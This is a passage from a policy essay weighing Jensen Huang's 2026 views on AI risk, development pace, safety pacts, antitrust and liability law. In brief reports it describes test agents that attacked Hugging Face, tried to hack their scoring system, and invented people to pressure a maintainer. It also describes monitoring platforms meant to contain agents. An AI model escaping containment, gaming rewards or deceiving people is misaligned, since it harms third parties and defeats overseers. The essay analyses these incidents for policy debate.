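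The assessment covered models up to 15 July 2026, almost four and a half years before the end of 2030. ChatGPT did not exist four and a half years before that cutoff. The finding therefore supports a low estimate for the near future, but it can't support Huang's estimate of zero through 2030.

How long the models will remain too weak depends partly on how much AI is speeding up AI research. METR examined this in November with far more access to Anthropic's private data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reported that much of the confidential evidence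 had several plausible interpretations, and that both the evaluators and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to put it together.

Readers can't easily judge for themselves, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but it leaves the public relying on the word of a few people with access. Huang made a similar complaint when he said an opinion is not scientific just because a scientist holds it.

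More open records would help forecasters. On the day of his *Guardian* interview, Hinton joined about 400 scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, in calling for an international body to set standards for containing AI models that can hack. According to Constantin, the body would also record each containment failure. Forecasters could then count these failures, as insurers do, but they would still have to judge how often a failure might grow into a catastrophe.

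## How fast AI should be developed

Huang told CBS, "We should go as fast as we can, irrespective of anyone else." He also said, "We should go as fast as we can, but not faster than we should," ruling out any speed that compromised safety. These statements are consistent if each company can tell when it is going too fast and can slow down even if others don't. People who want a slower pace doubt that companies can do either.

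### What Huang meant by "anyone else"

The headline of *Jensen Huang says there is '0% chance' AI destroys the world* (Shilov, 2026) puts the first answer next to Huang's dismissal of Anthropic's warnings, so a reader could easily take "anyone else" to mean Anthropic, but Huang named nobody. The fullest account of the 46-minute interview, Huxiu's Chinese-language *黄仁勋专访火力全开* (2026), translates the phrase as "whatever others do". Huang used it when Kent asked about slowing down, after she had told him that the heads of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to control the pace of frontier AI. He most likely meant other AI companies, including any that chose to slow down.

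Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown* took "we" to mean the United States, which would make "anyone else" other countries. Huang did say in the same interview that everyone expected the industry to help America prosper, but Kent's question was about companies. Neither reading fits the usual argument for racing, that a company or country must hurry because its rivals will. If the pace should not depend on anyone else, neither a rival's speed nor its caution is a reason to change it.

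### The All-In Summit and the Klein interview

Dina called the first answer the opposite of Huang's advice at the All-In Summit, where he said that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt it was out of control. Dina's headline wrongly dates that advice to August, which would have given Huang several weeks to change his mind. He spoke at the summit on Monday, 14 September. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (The Straits Times, 2026) gives that date, and Axios published *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call* (Scribner, 2026) the same day. *Trump phoned Jensen Huang onstage at the All-In Summit* (Stanciuc, 2026), published on 15 September by The Next Web, which also published Dina's article, places the summit on the Monday too.

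CBS released its excerpt only four days later, so Huang more likely changed his emphasis than his mind. Both of The Next Web's reporters paraphrased the advice, so nobody can compare its exact wording with what he told CBS.

His other remarks at the summit help explain how he could say both things. According to The Straits Times, he called Coxon courageous for speaking up and said organisations should take whistleblowers seriously. He then complained that the panic had created a false choice between fast innovation and safety. Someone who thinks speed and safety rarely conflict can tell companies to go as fast as possible nearly all the time and to pause only in emergencies.

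Nine days after the summit, Huang went further on Klein's podcast. Ruberry reported him saying that if labs insisted their products could not be controlled, "we have to shut the labs down". He was probably challenging labs to stop frightening people if they can control their products and to close if they cannot, more than proposing a policy.

Anthropic's researchers would not accept that choice. Evan Hubinger had said that the risk from current models was low and that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. A lab in that position can control its current models and still doubt that it will control the ones it builds in two years. Closing the lab now would be premature, but waiting until it has lost control might be too late. Huang's advice at the summit deals with this case better than his challenge to Klein, because a company can pace its work before anything goes badly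 wrong.

Taken together, Huang's statements form a coherent position. He thinks companies should go as fast as they safely can, slow down if they feel they are losing control, and close if control proves impossible. Each company should judge this by its own situation, whatever its competitors are doing. Dario Amodei differs mainly in thinking that the industry is already approaching the point at which it should slow down, and that no company can do much about it alone.

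### Who decides whether it is safe

Huang leaves the decision to the companies. IANS reported that at Dreamforce he called safety an engineering responsibility for individual companies. His challenge to Klein also depends on the lab admitting that its products are uncontrollable. He did not say who "we" were in "we have to shut the labs down". A lab with billions of dollars invested has a strong reason not to make that admission, and it might not know that it should. METR was not confident that Anthropic's own methods would have revealed a higher risk.

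It is also unclear whether the condition covers AI that is still being tested. In the CBS excerpt, Huang said that companies must not ship unsafe products, but the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested, as were those that attacked a real software project during the British exercise in July. A company could keep a promise never to ship an unsafe product and still cause a similar accident.

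In the full interview, according to Huxiu, Huang said the recent incidents showed that labs needed more secure sandboxes, which are sealed-off computer systems for running experiments, and closer monitoring of software during tests. He wanted labs to notify outsiders whose systems their software touched, and to publish their accidents so that the whole industry could learn from them. Although he wants competitors to share this information, he does not want them to agree on how fast to develop AI.

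### The case for speed

Huang's main argument is that people learn to make a technology safe by building and using it. At a G20 event in September, he compared AI to cars, which became safer as they developed (Hong, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil*). He told CBS that more people work on the safety of aircraft and air travel than on designing new planes. He said that most engineers in a young industry are trying to get the product to work at all, and that most of them move to testing and verification once it does. He thought AI labs had reached that stage within the previous six months or so and now had to give safety more researchers and computing power.

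The history of cars partly supports Huang. Americans are more than 90% less likely to die per mile driven than they were in the early 1920s, and nobody could have designed the airbag before there were fast cars and crashes to study. Amodei agrees that safety research needs capable models, which is why he saw little sense in a pause in 2023. He now wants time to study models roughly like today's before companies build much stronger ones. Huang expects companies to build stronger models and make them safe at the same time if they put enough engineers on safety.

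A second argument is that delay has victims too. Anyone who shares Amodei's hope that AI will soon help cure most major diseases has to count the people who would die waiting. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that advanced AI would eventually prevent 1% of those deaths, a figure chosen only for illustration. Each year of delay would then cost 600,000 lives. Among the 8 billion people now alive, a delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by this much to save as many:

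600,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.0075%, or about 1 in 13,000

Whether a year's delay is worthwhile therefore depends heavily on how large the risk is to begin with. If the risk is 10%, as Hubinger estimates, the delay would need to remove less than a thousandth of it to be worthwhile. The AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament put the chance of extinction by 2030 at 0.02%, in which case the delay would need to remove more than a third of the risk. The superforecasters put it at one in a million, and removing even all of that risk would not justify the delay. But a year of extra research might also make the following decades safer. On the superforecasters' estimate for 2100, 0.38%, the delay would need to remove only about a fiftieth of the risk. Looking only as far as 2030, as Huang does, leaves out much of the possible benefit of going slowly.

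The calculation assumes that slowing development of the most advanced models would delay every medical benefit by the same amount. This assumption favors faster development, because hospitals and drug companies could keep finding uses for existing models in the meantime. Amodei has also said that pacing would not mean halting technical progress.

The third argument is about China. In July, Huang argued that overreacting to fears about AI could slow its adoption and weaken America's competitive edge, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026). Trump put it much more bluntly on the Saturday before the CBS broadcast, writing "Whoever wins AI, WINS," as Hong reported. Huang was more moderate than Trump when he spoke with Kent. He said that Americans would also benefit if China found a cure for cancer or invented a new source of sustainable energy, and added that the United States must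 use its own strengths.

Huang's view that Chinese success is often good for America makes sense for knowledge, because a cure works wherever it was found. It fits less well with AI's military uses, where one country's lead threatens the others. Those uses make many people in Washington unwilling to slow down. Anyone who shares Huang's view has less reason to fear that a modest slowdown would be ruinous.

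### The case for slowing down

Cars became safer largely because engineers learned from crashes. Each crash killed a few people at most and left a wreck to examine, so the next model could be better. Nobody could learn from an accident that killed everyone. Huang's comparison of AI to cars holds for failures that humanity survives, and it depends on enough of those happening early enough for developers to learn how to prevent one that would kill everyone.

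Learning by use has worked so far. The Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did very little economic damage, and the UK AI Security Institute tightened its controls after its own incident. If AI failures get worse only gradually, small accidents will give warning of larger ones, and learning by use may be enough. If AI systems start to improve themselves quickly, what engineers learned from one generation may not apply to the next. Nobody knows which will happen.

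Faster development also leaves less time to learn from faults. Car makers had decades to do this. Investigators have to notice a fault, find its cause and test a repair, and these steps don't get much faster when a company develops models more quickly. METR published its first review of Anthropic's July models three months after the cutoff date. That delay does little harm if models change slowly, but if a company replaces its best model every few months, reviewers will always be describing one it has already replaced.

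Coxon feared that competitive pressure would eventually make Anthropic cut corners, and Samuel Marks gave it as a reason that companies kept building systems they could not reliably align. Carelessness has other causes too. The UK institute had no product to sell, but it still ran its July tests without watching the agents as they worked.

### A race between two companies

A simple example shows why a company might rush even if it would prefer that nobody did. Suppose that two equally good AI companies share a market worth $100 billion. If both are careful, or both rush, each gets half. If only one rushes, it gets $80 billion and the other gets $20 billion. Each company that rushes adds a 10% chance of an accident that would cost both companies $100 billion, because the public would turn against the whole industry. The table gives the average result for each company in billions of dollars.

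| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A 50, B 50 | A 10, B 70 |
| **A rushes** | A 70, B 10 | A 30, B 30 |

If B is careful, A makes $70 billion by rushing and $50 billion by being careful. If B rushes, A makes $30 billion by rushing and $10 billion by being careful. Either way, A makes $20 billion more by rushing, and the same is true of B. So both rush and make $30 billion each, although they would have made $50 billion each if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each company could truthfully say that it was going as fast as it could, regardless of what anyone else did.

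The table also leaves out everyone who does not own one of the companies. If the accident cost them $1 trillion, the 20% risk from both companies rushing would cost them $200 billion on average, and neither company would have to take that into account.

Huang could fairly reply that the result depends on the numbers. Rushing wins a company $30 billion of the market, but its expected cost is 10% of what the company would lose in an accident. If an accident would cost each company more than $300 billion, being careful would pay better whatever the other did, and there would be no dilemma. Huang's trust in each company's own judgement makes most sense if accidents would cost them that much.

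But a company acts on its own estimate of the risk. If one company's managers think that rushing adds a 1% chance of an accident, caution makes financial sense to them only if an accident would cost more than $3 trillion. They will rush, their more worried competitor will lose customers, and both will face the actual risk. The most optimistic company therefore tends to set the pace, even if it has misjudged the danger.

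An agreement can change the outcome by penalizing companies that rush. A penalty of more than $20 billion would make being careful the better choice in every case. If inspectors caught only half the companies that cheated, the penalty would have to be more than $40 billion. So a promise to go slowly is worth little unless outsiders can check that companies are keeping it.

An agreement is harder to keep when a foreign competitor hasn't signed it. If that competitor rushes and takes $60 billion of the market, the two careful companies share the rest and make $10 billion each, after allowing for the accidents it might cause. If all three rushed and took equal shares, each would make only about $3 billion, so the careful companies still do better under the agreement. If the foreign company took $80 billion, they would make nothing on average and would do slightly better by rushing too. By this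 reasoning, the United States can slow down somewhat while it is ahead, but not so much that China takes most of the market.

Real companies have more options than these. They deal with each other year after year, so one can slow down and see whether the other follows. A careful company may also win customers, as some car makers have by advertising their safety records, and that would support Huang's view that companies don't have to choose between speed and safety. Competing on safety works best for faults that customers can see. A buyer will pay for a model that doesn't delete files, but has little reason to pay extra for one that is slightly less likely to harm people who have never used it.

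### The pacing proposals

Amodei's essay of 12 September reads like an attempt to escape this dilemma. His first step is to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which would make cheating easier to detect. The second is for labs in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, which would let a lab slow down without losing ground to its main rivals. The third, agreements with authoritarian states, would deal with competitors outside that group. The order matters because Anthropic could take the first step alone and did so at once, while the third may take years or never happen.

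Sam Altman echoed Amodei's call within hours, and Elon Musk also agreed with it, according to Stanciuc. Altman had earlier argued that regulation would hinder AI companies, as Hong noted, but that month he took up the idea of a safety pact between the companies. Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella joined the calls for a "deliberate" pace a few days later, IANS reported.

A pact between AI companies would suit those that want to slow down but are afraid to do it alone. However, each company would have a strong incentive to interpret its promises loosely once a competitor pulled ahead. Competition law may also prevent such a pact, since it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

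On 30 November OpenAI made a more definite proposal, which The Next Web described in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, suggested that labs agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Unlike Huang's rule about not shipping unsafe products, these limits can apply before a lab releases a model.

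Such limits need a measure of ability, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one word at a time (strictly, one word or piece of a word) and gives a probability to every word that might come next. If it gave the words that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, then

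perplexity = (1/*p*₁ × 1/*p*₂ × … × 1/*p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

Suppose a model gave the first word a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8. Its perplexity would be the square root of 2 × 8, which is 4, meaning that on average it was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a limit would presumably be a level that labs agreed not to go below until they had shown their safeguards were good enough. The measure is attractive for an agreement between rivals because it is a single number that anyone with access to the model and the same text can check.

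Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. Predicting the next word of a document is a different skill from planning an attack on a computer network or carrying out a week of research.

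Kaplan also thought the measure would be easy to game and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and gets a reward when it succeeds. A model can become much better at the tasks without becoming any better at predicting text, so a lab that had reached the floor could keep making its model more powerful without breaking the agreement. More reinforcement learning would be an unfortunate side effect, because a model that learns from rewards can also learn to cheat to get them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hack the system that scored them.

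Kaplan's objections are to the way the limit would be measured, and they don't rule out agreed limits. Labs could measure performance on difficult tasks instead, or use several measures together, though each added measure would give them more to argue about. Someone would also have to decide whether a lab's safeguards were adequate, a decision Huang leaves to the lab. By December, the two companies that people most often thought Huang was criticising in September were publicly discussing how to measure a limit, while his own condition, "not faster than we should", still had no measure.

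### Nvidia's safety platform

Huang's practical answer was the Open Agent Safety Platform, which Nvidia released on 28 September, eight days after the broadcast. According to Hong, it has two main parts. OpenShell runs AI agents in isolated environments and restricts the files, tools, networks and passwords they can reach. Sentry monitors the agents from outside, on separate Nvidia processors. Nvidia says Sentry can quarantine and stop an agent within milliseconds if the agent tries to leave its boundary. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, said the platform could have stopped the Hugging Face breach if frontier labs had used it early in testing their models.

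That is plausible, because the agents in that attack reached systems they were not supposed to reach. The separate processors are also a sensible precaution, since an agent that took over the computer it was running on would not automatically control the monitor. The platform fits Huang's argument that safety is a matter of engineering. He offered labs a tool that might let them maintain their pace, and in the press release he said people would realise AI's potential only "if we solve AI safety". He was describing a problem that engineers had yet to solve, which is also Amodei's reason for wanting more time.

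The platform protects less against the other dangers. It can't stop a lab from switching off the restrictions, and the UK institute deliberately left its agents connected to the internet in July. Useful agents also need permission to send messages and change files. The agent that invented several people to pressure a software maintainer did much of its harm through ordinary accounts and messages, so a monitor would have had to recognise the deceit in them to catch it. A boundary around an agent also wouldn't help if the person who set it up wanted a weapon and the agent was following instructions.

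## Whether existing law is enough

Huang wants courts and regulators to apply existing law if a lab's safeguards fail. He also accused the companies calling for new rules of trying to escape the existing ones. His advice could be sound even if that accusation is false, because whether these companies want to avoid a law doesn't change its effect.

### Huang's position on regulation

In June 2026 Huang told the Associated Press that AI needed some government regulation and safety standards (Boak 2026, *Jensen Huang on his relationship with Trump*). By September he was emphasizing more what governments should not regulate. At a G20 meeting in North Carolina early that month, he urged ministers to regulate "actual and pragmatic harm" instead of "hypothetical, theoretical harm" (Hong). He also told them that the worst outcome for a country was to be left behind.

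Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, took a similar position at the meeting. He said the United States wanted other countries to write rules only for "novel" situations involving AI, according to The Standard's *Nvidia CEO urges G20 to avoid AI rules on theoretical harms*. Executives from OpenAI and Anthropic also attended, and Gizmodo's *AI CEOs Try to Persuade World Leaders* describes them as ready to help the administration argue against strict regulation less than two weeks before Amodei called for a slowdown.

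Huang took his strongest position against new laws at Dreamforce on 15 September, when he said, "We don't need any new laws. We don't need new regulations" (Stanciuc, 2026, *"We don't need any new laws," Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). He was more flexible two days later, at a meeting on AI that King Charles held in Scotland. He said AI was a technology and that lawmakers should regulate the products people build with it. He added that industries such as healthcare and transport already had rules, and that governments should watch for cases in which AI "goes wrong" and add laws where they proved necessary (Stanciuc, 2026, *Regulate the products*).

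He gave Klein an example the following week. If the rules for self-driving taxis had gaps, he said, the federal road safety agency should fill them, and he would support more regulation (董). Dina reported that he also backed third-party safety auditors for AI labs, but did not say whether he thought the law should require them. Roach (2026), in *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'*, also understood him not to oppose regulation in general. So he probably exaggerated his view at Dreamforce. He seems to want governments to regulate AI through the industries that use it, and to add rules when the existing ones have failed.

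There is a good argument for waiting to legislate. Lawfare points out that many bills treat AI as a static technology, with definitions that may not fit the next generation of models. An outdated law can burden harmless products and miss dangerous ones, and legislatures are slow to repeal their mistakes.

Huang's own comparisons support his case less well. In Scotland he said that releasing an untested AI product was like releasing an unfinished omelette, car or aircraft engine. But an American airline cannot fly a new type of engine until the Federal Aviation Administration has certified it, and car makers must certify that their cars meet federal safety standards before selling them. These are forms of advance regulation, meaning rules that a maker must meet whether or not its product has hurt anyone. No American agency does this for general-purpose AI models, which can write software,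 answer medical questions and operate computers without belonging to any one industry. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not part of any product that an existing safety agency inspects, such as a car or medical device.

### The laws he meant

Huang told CBS that, if you "read between the lines", the companies were "actually not asking for more laws" and wanted relief from existing ones (Hong). The published quotations don't name the laws, but three days later he told Klein that he meant antitrust (competition) law and product liability. According to Dina, he said he had never before heard chief executives ask for relief from either so that they could pace themselves.

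In his September essay, Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations between labs. The request may have grown, because Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. The administration called this "moat-digging," implying that the companies wanted to keep competitors out. Senators Banks and Schiff introduced a much more limited bill in July that would let labs share information about threats (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*).

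The evidence that labs asked for relief from product liability is weaker. 董 reported that some American officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, had said AI companies wanted this relief, but the officials did not name the companies. The waiver in Amodei's essay concerned competition, not product liability.

Huang was wrong, at least about Anthropic, to say that the companies were not asking for more laws. In June, its CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move very slowly. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted mandatory tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and AI that automates its own development. Anthropic was also asking for an exemption from an existing law.

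Huang's suspicion is more convincing if it is about what new laws might do, whatever the companies intend. Safety rules can weaken liability. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that patients generally could not bring state-law claims over the safety of medical devices that had passed the federal government's strictest approval process. Congress had also limited what nuclear companies would have to pay after an accident, in 1957, because private companies were unwilling to build power stations without a limit. An AI lab with a government certificate might similarly argue that nobody could sue it. Lawmakers can prevent this by stating in the law that passing a test is no defence in court, so the danger is more a reason to draft AI laws carefully than to have none.

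### Competition law and safety pacts

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A typical violation is a deal between rivals to produce less so that prices stay high. A deal to improve products more slowly looks similar. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American car makers of violating the act by conspiring to hold back devices that reduced pollution, and the companies settled.

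Good intentions are not much of a defence in antitrust law. A professional society had banned its engineers from competing on price, arguing that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

On 18 September, the day CBS published its excerpt, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to slow AI down. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the complaint relies on public statements, contains no leaked documents and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Amodei had written that a waiver would be necessary, and two days later Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic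 and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The consumers argue that the companies knowingly took a legal risk. They want a court order and triple damages.

The case doesn't show that every safety agreement is illegal. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks labs have more room to cooperate than the argument about a waiver suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether existing principles could separate genuine safety cooperation from collusion. Sharing the results of safety tests should be fairly easy to defend, because each lab stays free to compete. A limit on how capable models may become is legally much riskier. Companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan, but a favourable answer would not stop private citizens from suing.

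Some critics of the labs agree with Huang about the exemption but about little else. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse, but propose structured safety talks until Washington provides leadership. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself, and thinks the current race between largely unregulated companies is likely to lead to the worst outcomes.

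Their position is easier to defend than Huang's. Antitrust law doesn't stop a lab from slowing down alone, which is what Huang advises. If a lab would lose too much ground to competitors by doing that, labs can slow down together only if antitrust law allows their agreement or the government sets a limit for all of them. A legal limit would need no exemption, because the labs would be obeying a rule rather than making a deal. Anyone who rejects the exemption therefore has an extra reason to consider regulation, unless they are confident, as Huang is, that labs won't need to slow down together.

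### How existing law covers harm from AI

Many of the people AI could hurt have no contract with the company that made it. *Demystifying the AI Discourse* (Hu and Sobel, 2026) notes that the year's incidents raised new concerns about "rogue" AI harming third parties. These third parties usually have to rely on negligence, product liability or criminal law.

A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and somebody suffers harm as a result. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. A company should take a precaution if

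cost of the precaution < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm

Suppose that watching AI agents during a test costs $1 million and lowers the chance of a $500 million accident by one percentage point. The precaution prevents $5 million of damage on average, so a lab that skips it is negligent under the formula. The formula makes companies consider accidents that have not happened, so even ordinary negligence law deals with what Huang would call hypothetical harm, although courts apply the formula after an accident has happened.

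Negligence law is hard to apply to AI. Courts have few accepted standards for how carefully a lab should contain its agents, and victims may struggle to prove what caused an agent's behaviour. In many states, people who lose money but suffer no injury or property damage cannot sue a stranger for negligence, and cyberattacks often cause only financial loss.

Product liability can be easier for victims because they sometimes need to prove only that a product was defective, not that its maker was careless. American courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide to proceed, but the parties settled before trial. Product liability is also poorly suited to accidents during testing. OpenAI had not sold anyone the agents that attacked Hugging Face,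 so there may have been no product to sue over.

Criminal law works well when a person uses AI as a tool. Someone who clones a grandson's voice to steal from his grandmother has committed fraud, just as if he had imitated the voice himself. Dina reported that Huang told Klein that companies shipping unsafe products also faced civil and possibly criminal liability. But most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind. The main federal hacking law punishes people who knowingly or intentionally break into computers, and a lab whose agents escape from a test and break into computers did not intend the break-in. The same law lets victims sue hackers but expressly rules out claims for the negligent design of software.

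### Liability compared with advance regulation

The economist Steven Shavell set out the standard comparison in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability encourages care because companies expect to pay for the harm they do. Shavell argued that whether this works better than advance regulation depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

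A company's ability to pay and its chance of escaping a lawsuit both limit how much it expects to lose from an accident:

average payment = chance of the accident × chance that a court makes the company pay × amount it can pay

The table applies this to a company with $100 billion. The probabilities are only for illustration.

| | Fraud | Cyberattack | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the accident | 10% | 1% | 0.01% |
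| Harm if it happens | $1 million | $500 billion | 8 billion deaths |
| Chance that a court makes the company pay | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Average harm | $100,000 | $5 billion | 800,000 deaths |
| Average payment | $50,000 | $500 million | $0 |

In the fraud case, the company expects to pay for half of the harm it causes. A higher chance of successful lawsuits would close the gap, and the police can also pursue the fraudster. Existing law is reasonably adequate here, and requiring government approval for every voice program would cost far more than it was worth.

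The company expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm from the cyberattack, which is on the scale that Amodei feared. So it has a financial reason to spend only up to $500 million on prevention, although the damage averages $5 billion. A small company would have even less to lose. Victims may also be unable to trace the agents, or have business reasons not to sue. 冷眸 reports that about 700 of OpenAI's agents carried out some 17,600 attack actions against Hugging Face in July, and that Nvidia bought Hugging Face for $13 billion in September. Huang's company would now have a say in whether Hugging Face sued OpenAI, one of Nvidia's biggest customers.

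After an extinction there would be no court, no victim to compensate and no company to pay, so the threat of a lawsuit gives a lab no reason to prevent one. Its managers would still have a strong motive to avoid their own deaths. But that motive helps only if they recognise the danger, and the most optimistic managers are the least likely to do so.

The best argument for Huang is that companies know more about their own activities than regulators do. Shavell thought this was generally true, and it is especially true of frontier AI. An agency that could not tell dangerous models from safe ones would delay useful products and approve harmful ones. In August, David Sacks, a technology investor who had advised Trump on AI, raised a related objection. He warned that "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, would make models wait for approval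 and handicap the United States against China, according to Fortune (2026). Such delays are plausible, since METR took months to complete a light review of one Anthropic assessment.

However, METR's reviews of Anthropic suggested that the labs do not fully understand the risk either. Governments can also require labs to test their models and report accidents without deciding which models to approve. Such rules would give regulators, courts and competing labs more of the knowledge they lack. The cost would be easier to limit if the rules covered only the few companies that train the most capable models.

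Shavell concluded that societies should often use liability and regulation together. Huang accepts this for cars, which have both safety standards and lawsuits. He treats frontier AI differently because its worst harms are still hypothetical, but liability works worst for those harms.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, offers the best defense of liability law. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposed that courts impose punitive damages on companies for smaller accidents that could have been catastrophic. A lab would then pay for the risk of extinction in advance, since no one could collect damages afterward.

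Suppose that a lab carelessly tests a model that has a one in a million chance of killing everyone. If each life counts as $10 million, which is close to the values American regulators use, the average loss is

8 billion × $10 million ÷ 1,000,000 = $80 billion

Suppose also that the same carelessness has a 20% chance of causing an accident that people survive. If the court added $400 billion to the compensation for that accident, the lab would expect to pay an extra $80 billion (20% of $400 billion). It would then have a financial reason to take any precaution worth taking, without a regulator telling it what to do.

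The proposal suits Huang's wish to hold companies accountable for things that have happened. But to set the penalty, a court would have to estimate the chance of extinction, and Huang thinks such estimates have no scientific basis. The penalty could also be too large to collect. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at one in 5,000. At $10 million a life, the expected loss across the industry is $16 trillion, more than three times the roughly $5 trillion that Boak gave as Nvidia's market value. Weil would require labs to carry insurance, which would bring in more money and give insurers a reason to inspect the labs. But no insurer could cover losses on that scale.

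Huge penalties would also give labs a reason to hide near misses, which Huang wants them to publish. And if the first serious accident were the fatal one, the court would have had no smaller case to judge before it.

American courts could not easily adopt Weil's proposal under current law. They generally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and in 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be constitutional. Since the Hugging Face attack did little damage, even nine times the compensation would be a small sum for OpenAI. Judges or legislators would therefore have to change the law substantially to adopt the proposal. This makes the most promising way of using liability to guard against catastrophe hard to reconcile with Huang's preference for existing law.

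### Washington and the states

The Trump administration has already used an existing law to restrict AI models without waiting for a disaster. In June it placed export controls on Anthropic's latest models, and the company closed all public access to them, Boak reported. One of the models, Mythos 5, later returned in a limited form with more safeguards, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*.

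This supports Huang's case that governments have some power without new laws. But Congress designed export controls to keep sensitive technology away from foreign countries, not to set rules for how a lab contains its agents or what tests it runs. The controls also leave much to officials' judgement. Huang told the Associated Press that national security should come first, but that the government had to be "very specific about the risk" before making policies for export controls. A clear law might specify the risk better than officials improvising with an old one.

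The administration's other main tool is voluntary early access, in which labs can let the federal government use a new model up to 30 days early. Axios noted in September that the country had no mandatory national framework for AI companies, although Congress was considering several bills, including a Stop Rogue AI Act.

Trump's position softened during the autumn. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026) reported in early November that he had said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Both statements are compatible with Huang's view that some rules are acceptable if they don't slow the industry much.

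At the other extreme, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would ban superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal department to oversee it. The bill would also ban systems with certain "precursor" traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). It has not become law. In November Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Unlike liability, a ban can address extinction directly, but it would also deprive people of any benefits of the banned AI, even if the danger turned out to be small.

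California's SB 53, a state law in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, and they face fines of up to $1 million for each violation. The law protects employees who report dangers. It does not require developers to get approval for their models, and it lets them decide most of what their plans contain.

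Anthropic supported SB 53. In a post archived by The Code, Amodei stressed the bill's $500 million threshold, which he said left smaller companies out. Two years earlier, when California was debating a stricter bill, SB 1047, Anthropic had asked lawmakers to rely more on liability after a catastrophe and less on enforcement before one. That position was much closer to what Huang recommends now.

New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, whereas California generally allows 15 days. The federal government could challenge both laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to contest state AI laws that the administration considers too burdensome, though an executive order can't repeal a state law by itself.

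California's law might not require a lab to report an attack like the 2026 Hugging Face one. The law counts a loss of control over a model as a reportable incident if somebody is injured or killed, and the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developers to get around safety controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, so a lab could argue that a similar attack did not qualify. Huang said in Scotland that governments should add laws when AI goes wrong and the existing ones fall short. By that standard, he has a good reason to support requiring labs to report such attacks even when nobody gets hurt.

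## Motives on both sides and the press reaction

Huang questioned both the evidence and the motives of people who predict extinction. Hong reported that Huang told CBS they "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", though he didn't know what those were.

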